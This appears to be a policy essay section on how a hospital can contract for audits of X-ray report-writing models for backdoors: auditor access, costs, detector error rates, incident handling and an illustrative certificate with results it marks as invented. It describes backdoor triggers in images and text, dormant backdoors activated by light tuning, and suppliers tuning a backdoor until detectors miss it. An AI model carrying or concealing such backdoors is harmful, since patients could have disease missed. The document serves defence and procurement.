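Contractors may object that an audit exposes their trade secrets. This objection is weak for the weights, because the hospital receives them anyway and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement. The training data and settings are more sensitive, because they may be the contractor's main commercial advantage and the X-rays are also part of patients' medical records.

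Instead of giving the auditor a copy of the data, a contractor could run the auditor's data filter on its own premises under supervision, much as NIST ran the TrojAI teams' detectors on models it kept hidden. But an auditor who gets back only a score can't investigate anything odd in the data, so the contract should allow supervised access to the examples the filter flags.

Under California's SB 813, verification organisations can remove trade secrets from the documents they submit to the state, but if they publish a version, they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. They also have to keep the full text for five years. The hospital could give its contractor the same right for written reports, provided the certificate lists whatever the auditor didn't get to see.

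Keeping some audit details secret also protects buyers, because a dishonest contractor who knew a detector's exact settings could adjust a backdoor until the detector missed it. In its request, CAISI asks which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities, and disclosing those settings is a plausible example. The auditor should publish error rates and the general kinds of trigger covered, but keep the individual test triggers private.

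The burden on small suppliers is a more serious objection. An audit costs about the same whether the contractor sells one model or a hundred, so it burdens small firms most. Lawmakers often address this with thresholds, as Illinois did. Banerjee and Aarne likewise limit their proposals to frontier models, partly to spare smaller projects unnecessary costs. That makes sense for national security, which is their subject, but a small contractor's model can harm a patient just as badly as a large one's. For purchases like the hospital's, the requirements should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, whatever the size of the supplier.

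A public system of auditors also costs money to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that an earlier version of the state's auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year and presumably pass it on to customers. Even a voluntary scheme can meet resistance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* records that technology trade associations opposed a bill that AI safety groups supported.

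Buyers could share the most expensive part of an audit, which is measuring the detector's error rate on X-ray models. At three processor-hours per model, training 40 test models would take 120 processor-hours, and training 300 clean ones would take 900. A group of hospitals could supply the X-rays and pay for one set of models, then use it for every contractor who tunes the same base model, as long as the test models stayed secret. The contractor's share of the work can be small. Saving copies of a LoRA adapter during training takes little storage, since an adapter with 20 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a whole 7-billion-parameter model.

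### What the hospital should ask for

The table separates what laws and standards already require from what researchers have proposed. The last column contains inferences from the experiments, and no rule includes these inferences.

| Requirement | In a law or standard | Proposed by researchers | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for the auditor | ETSI requires hashes of components | Bucknall and colleagues argue for access to weights, data and documents | Supply the base model too, keep any adapter as a separate file, and use the base developer's official code |
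| Both modalities | ETSI requires developers to manage the risks of a modality the system doesn't use | TIJO's designers search for image and text triggers together | Search text even if users can send only images |
| The buyer's own domain | ETSI requires the buyer to repeat evaluations before use | Liang and colleagues test triggers across domains | Use images from both the buyer and the supplier |
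| Detector error rates | AB 1405 requires auditors to explain the basis of their accuracy claims | Yan and colleagues test detectors on unusually trained backdoors | Give the number of models tested and how closely they resemble the buyer's |
| Audits after changes | ETSI recommends new tests after major updates | Li and colleagues show that tuning can activate a backdoor | Repeat the scan after any change to the model |
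| Monitoring and incidents | ETSI requires logs and an incident plan | Banerjee and Aarne recommend real-time monitoring | Keep the original image behind every alarm |
| An independent auditor | AB 1405 and SB 813 restrict conflicts of interest | Not a subject of the detection papers | Let the buyer choose and pay the auditor |

Most of these requirements would be useless if the contract required the hospital to prove that the contractor acted on purpose, because an audit usually can't show intent. The contract should define the defect by the model's behaviour, for example as a mark or phrase that makes the model miss disease it would otherwise report. The contractor would then have to repair or replace the model, whoever caused the defect. An honest contractor might dislike carrying this risk, but it is better able than the hospital to discover that one clinic's machine prints a grey square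 on its images.

The contract also needs a procedure for handling alarms, since most would be false if backdoors are rare. The hospital could suspend the model while the auditor investigates the suspicious pattern, and the contractor should have a fixed time to explain the result. The hospital should be able to reject the model if the pattern reliably makes it miss disease, but a raw detector score shouldn't be enough to end the contract.

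Buyers may read ETSI's rule on unused modalities too loosely. In some models, an altered image can set off a backdoor planted in text, so the hospital could still be at risk even though it has removed the text box and sends the same question with every X-ray. The contract should require separate searches of images and text, plus a search for triggers that need both, and the auditor should report how much effort went into each.

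The word "major" also makes ETSI's advice on updates too lenient. The tuning that activated Li and colleagues' dormant backdoor was so light that a supplier might well call it a minor update. A simpler rule is to require a new scan whenever a model file's hash changes. Even if the file stays the same, a trigger that used to fail may start to work when the hospital buys a new scanner, changes its image compression or rewrites the fixed question. After such a change, the auditor could repeat only the tests that use the hospital's own images.

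After an incident, the hospital will want the exact input that caused it. ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but a log of only the report text would be of little help. The hospital should keep the original X-ray, before any compression, together with the question, the answer and the model's hash. ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", so the hospital should keep an earlier model or a manual procedure that it can return to within hours. The manual procedure is safer, because an earlier model from the same contractor might have the same backdoor.

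The contractor should also have to report problems. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, an Illinois bill gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The hospital could ask for the same deadlines, starting when the contractor learns of a suspected backdoor in the model, its base model or the training data. This duty should last as long as the hospital uses the model, because people may discover a poisoned dataset years after the sale.

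Finally, the hospital should choose the auditor. The contractor may still pay, but SB 813 sensibly bars verification organisations from accepting payment that depends on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors also can't evaluate their own work or seek a job with the audited company during the audit. A detector's designers could still run it for the hospital under these rules, but someone else should first measure how often it is wrong.

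### Two certificates for the same model

Suppose the auditor finishes the work and finds no backdoor. A certificate in this situation rests on the auditor's judgement and is not a mathematical proof. The contractor would probably like it to read as follows:

> This model has passed an independent white-box audit and is free of backdoors. The audit used a leading detector with 94% accuracy and covered both images and text.

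Every part of this certificate could mislead the hospital. The auditor found no backdoor, but that doesn't show there is none. "White-box" doesn't specify which files the auditor had. The 94% is CLIP-Inspector's accuracy on a set of mostly backdoored CLIP-type models, not on models that write reports. "Both images and text" could mean two separate searches, which would miss a trigger that needs both. The certificate also doesn't identify the file, so the contractor could attach it to next year's version.

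California's AB 1405 provides better wording. Auditors' reports under that law have to describe the limitations of the audit, including anything within its scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. The law's requirements for auditors start in 2029, but the hospital can put the same sentence in a contract today. With invented results, a certificate for its model might then read:

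> This certificate reports a search for backdoors in the model file with hash [value], completed on 7 October 2026. The auditor had the model's weights, its separate LoRA adapter, the public base model and the 20,000 training examples that the contractor declared, but not the training logs, and assumed that the base model was clean. The auditor searched for image patches, faint patterns across the whole image, and phrases of up to five tokens, using 500 X-rays from the hospital and 500 from the contractor, all showing disease. None that the auditor found made the model report a healthy chest on more than 2% of these X-rays. A separate team tested the same method, with the same threshold, on 40 other X-ray models. The method missed 2 of 20 models with backdoors (95% confidence interval 1% to 32%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models (0.1% to 25%). All the planted backdoors were of the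 kinds listed above. The auditor did not search for triggers that combine an image with a phrase, for everyday objects as triggers, or for backdoors that leave one finding out of an otherwise accurate report. A supplier who knows this method may be able to defeat it. These results apply only to this file, running on the base developer's official code. They lapse on 7 October 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the code, the fixed question or the processing of images.

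The certificate has an expiry date because detectors and attacks both improve, even if the model file stays the same. It leaves out any probability that the model is clean, because the auditor doesn't know the base rate of backdoored models.

The contract should forbid quoting the audit result without the paragraph on what the auditor didn't search for, because the contractor's sales staff might otherwise quote only the sentence about finding nothing. The contractor might complain that nobody will buy a model with such a discouraging document attached, but that paragraph is the most useful part for the hospital. The auditor did not test objects as triggers, so the hospital should break down its own test results by implants, tubes and other visible features. Because a backdoor might make the model omit a single finding, radiologists who recheck a sample of reports should look for missing findings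 as well as wrong ones. The auditor also only assumed that the base model was clean, so someone at the hospital should be responsible for watching for news about that model.
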